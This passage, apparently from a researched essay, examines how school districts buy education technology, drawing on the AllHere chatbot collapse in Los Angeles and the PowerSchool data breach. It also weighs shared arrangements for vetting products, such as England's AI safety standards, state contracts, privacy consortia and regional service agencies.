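Smith-Griffin has pleaded not guilty. The charges concern what she told investors, who put in nearly $10 million, not what she told Los Angeles. If professional investors missed false accounts for more than three years, a district's bid panel was unlikely to catch them from the paperwork alone. But if AllHere claimed the same customers in its bid, one call to New York City would have exposed the false claim. A district official later defended choosing AllHere by citing favorable press coverage of the company.

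Los Angeles says it paid about $3 million, received services worth that amount and suffered no financial harm. The public has learned little about how the district made its decision. Carvalho promised a task force to examine the project, but by March 2026 there had been no public announcement about it, according to Education Week (2026). That February, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office. When he resigned in June, prosecutors had not charged him with any crime. Dale's *Newly-released letters show LAUSD moved to fire Carvalho before he resigned* describes a letter in which the school board accused him of accepting $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere and of attending dinners while the district was choosing a vendor. His lawyers contested the allegations and said earlier district inquiries had cleared him. Carvalho has said he had no part in choosing AllHere.

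Purchasing rules can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with software. In a separate Los Angeles case, an employee allegedly gave top bid scores to a firm she had a hidden relationship with, according to court documents (Education Week, 2026). The district found out through a tip at a conference, almost two years after one of those scores. In Florida, *OIG says Broward Schools staff misled board on purchase of laptops* (Gillespie, 2026) reports that the Broward County inspector general found in September 2026 that staff had misled the school board about a laptop purchase. The inspector general did not call this misconduct. The board relied on what its staff told it, so it had no way to notice, and small districts rarely have an inspector general to investigate.

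### One supplier, thousands of districts

PowerSchool sells a student information system, a database of a district's enrollment, grades, attendance and family contacts, and sometimes medical notes and Social Security numbers. In December 2024, an intruder used a stolen login to enter the company's customer support portal, which did not require a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. Support staff used the portal to reach customers' databases, so the login gave the intruder access to the records of thousands of districts in the United States and Canada. The security news site BleepingComputer reported that the intruder claimed to have data on about 62 million students and 9.5 million teachers.

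PowerSchool paid a ransom for a promise to delete the stolen data. In May 2025, extortionists used the data anyway to demand money from individual districts. A 19-year-old Massachusetts college student pleaded guilty that year over the attack and was sentenced to four years in prison.

No single school board could have made PowerSchool require a second login step, but districts did control some of the company's access. The privacy commissioners of Ontario and Alberta investigated the breach in their provinces and reported in November 2025 that school authorities had left important security terms out of their contracts and had not limited PowerSchool's remote access to the times when it was needed. Many American districts were probably in the same position, since few have staff who would know to ask about that setting.

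Many districts used PowerSchool partly because a student information system is hard to replace. Teachers enter grades in it, other programs draw their class lists from it, and it produces the attendance and enrollment reports that states require. A district that switches has to move years of records and retrain everyone. Software that already produces a state's reports has an advantage with every other district in that state. PowerSchool also grew by buying other education companies, including Schoology, which runs online classrooms, and Naviance, which handles college applications.

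As a result, thousands of boards, each making its own choice, gave one company, PowerSchool, access to their records. The same pattern appeared with Instructure, which makes the online classroom system Canvas. An attack on Instructure in May 2026 led several schools to pay a ransom, according to EdSurge's *School IT Officials Worried About AI Adoption, Cybersecurity* (2026).

### Ways to share the technical work

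A careful test of a chatbot costs about the same whether one district uses the result or a thousand do. Several arrangements move some of the checking above the district level, though they differ in how much testing they involve.

| Arrangement | Who tests the product | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| England's national standards | Suppliers, with checks by each school | Government for the standards, schools for the products |
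| State-negotiated contract | The state agency, as thoroughly as it chooses | The state, or districts at the state's price |
| Shared privacy agreement | Usually nobody | Districts and states that join |
| Regional service agency | The agency's technical staff, if it offers this | Districts through fees, often with state aid |

England's Department for Education published standards for web filters and monitoring in 2023. It asks each school to name the people responsible, review its system at least once a year, and block harmful material without unreasonably affecting lessons. The last requirement differs from CIPA, which penalizes schools only for blocking too little. Filtering companies publish self-assessments through the UK Safer Internet Centre, and a school can run a free online test to check whether its filter blocks known child abuse and terrorist material.

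The department extended this approach to AI. It published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and issued a revised version as standards a year later. A product for children should, for instance, keep filtering throughout a long conversation, resist prompts meant to bypass its safeguards, and alert staff to signs of danger. Suppliers have to build and test these features, while schools remain responsible for which product they choose and how students use it. The department does not certify products, so schools still rely on suppliers' claims, but they can ask every supplier the same questions.

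Ofsted, the national inspectorate, checks whether schools keep children safe, including online, while the FCC relies on certification. But inspectors come mostly from teaching and visit a school for a few days every few years. They can ask to see the annual filter review and question staff about it, but testing chatbots is not their job. No published study appears to show whether the standards have reduced what students see or improved the products. England's school system is also far more centralized than that of the United States, so an American state would be a closer equivalent than the federal government.

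Some states already buy products for their schools. In 2024, New Hampshire approved about $2.3 million to offer its schools Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy. A state office can negotiate a better price and get terms that a ten-teacher district could not, but that doesn't show that a product is safe. North Carolina supplied PowerSchool to its public schools, and the 2024 breach affected schools across the state. North Carolina had already decided to move to another system, which it did in 2025.

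Shared privacy agreements deal with a narrower problem, the time lawyers spend negotiating contracts. The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a network of districts and state groups, maintains a standard contract on student data. Once one district has signed it with a vendor, the vendor can offer the same terms to every other district in the state, and each can join with a signature. If 200 districts each use the same 50 products, this could replace 10,000 negotiations with 50. That saving is the best evidence for the agreements, because it follows from how they work, but it would not have solved the problem in Los Angeles, which already had the promises it needed from AllHere. The standard contract also gives districts a right to audit the vendor, but this helps only if someone has the skill to carry out the audit.

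Regional service agencies can supply that skill. New York's Boards of Cooperative Educational Services, Texas's education service centers and Pennsylvania's intermediate units provide services that their member districts could not afford alone. If 20 districts shared a specialist who costs $120,000 a year, each would pay $6,000, which is about 0.2% of the $3.2 million budget of a typical district with 150 students. Hiring the specialist alone would take nearly 4% of that budget. The specialist could try opening alert links without logging in, switch off remote access that nobody needs, and read what a chatbot sends to its servers.

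Agencies vary widely in what they offer, and a specialist with 20 clients could spend only about two weeks a year on each. Nobody seems to have measured whether districts that belong to strong agencies have fewer breaches or better software, so the case for the agencies rests mostly on the arithmetic of sharing specialists. They also keep the work close to schools, and a district can usually refuse their advice.

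### What local boards can do better

Laboratory tests can measure how often a chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, but they can't settle whether eight-year-olds should talk to chatbots at school. Parents disagree about that, and a local board that gets it wrong has to face them at its next meeting. In April 2026, the Los Angeles board responded to parents' concerns by setting screen time limits for each grade (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026, *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure*).

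Technology leaders also showed more support for state controls on data security and student safety than on teaching tools. In CoSN's survey, 69% wanted only nonbinding state guidance on AI tools for teaching, and 14% wanted a list of approved options. On data security, 20% wanted an approved list and another 18% wanted formal requirements. On student safety, 24% wanted a list and 15% wanted requirements. Even in these areas, most preferred guidance, partly because they expected states to issue mandates without paying for them.

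Local staff also know their students. A state reviewer can find that a monitoring product flags the word "kill," but a teacher knows that the class is reading *Macbeth*. Staff also know which disabled students have needs that may rule out a product that suits everyone else. Schools can try a tool with a small group and gather public comment, which a state can't do for a particular school. Natalie Milman, who teaches educational technology leadership at George Washington University, told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that schools should do both before rolling out any tool.

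Consent is a weaker argument in practice than in theory, because families can only agree to something they know about. The Hechinger Report quotes a father, Tim Reiland, who did not know that his children's previous school monitored them, and the Knight First Amendment Institute went to court to learn how one district uses its software. In Los Angeles, the teachers' union demanded a say over AI tools after Ed failed, according to LAist. A local board is close enough to parents to ask for their consent first, but it has to choose to do so.

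A mistake in a statewide purchase also affects more schools. If California had chosen Ed for every school, the collapse of one company would have disrupted the whole state, and officials who had praised the product would have had to admit the error. Because districts chose separately, others could wait and see what happened in Los Angeles. But choosing separately did not protect districts from the PowerSchool breach, because most were choosing among the same few suppliers. A state could limit both risks by testing several products, publishing the results, and leaving each district free to buy any of them or none.
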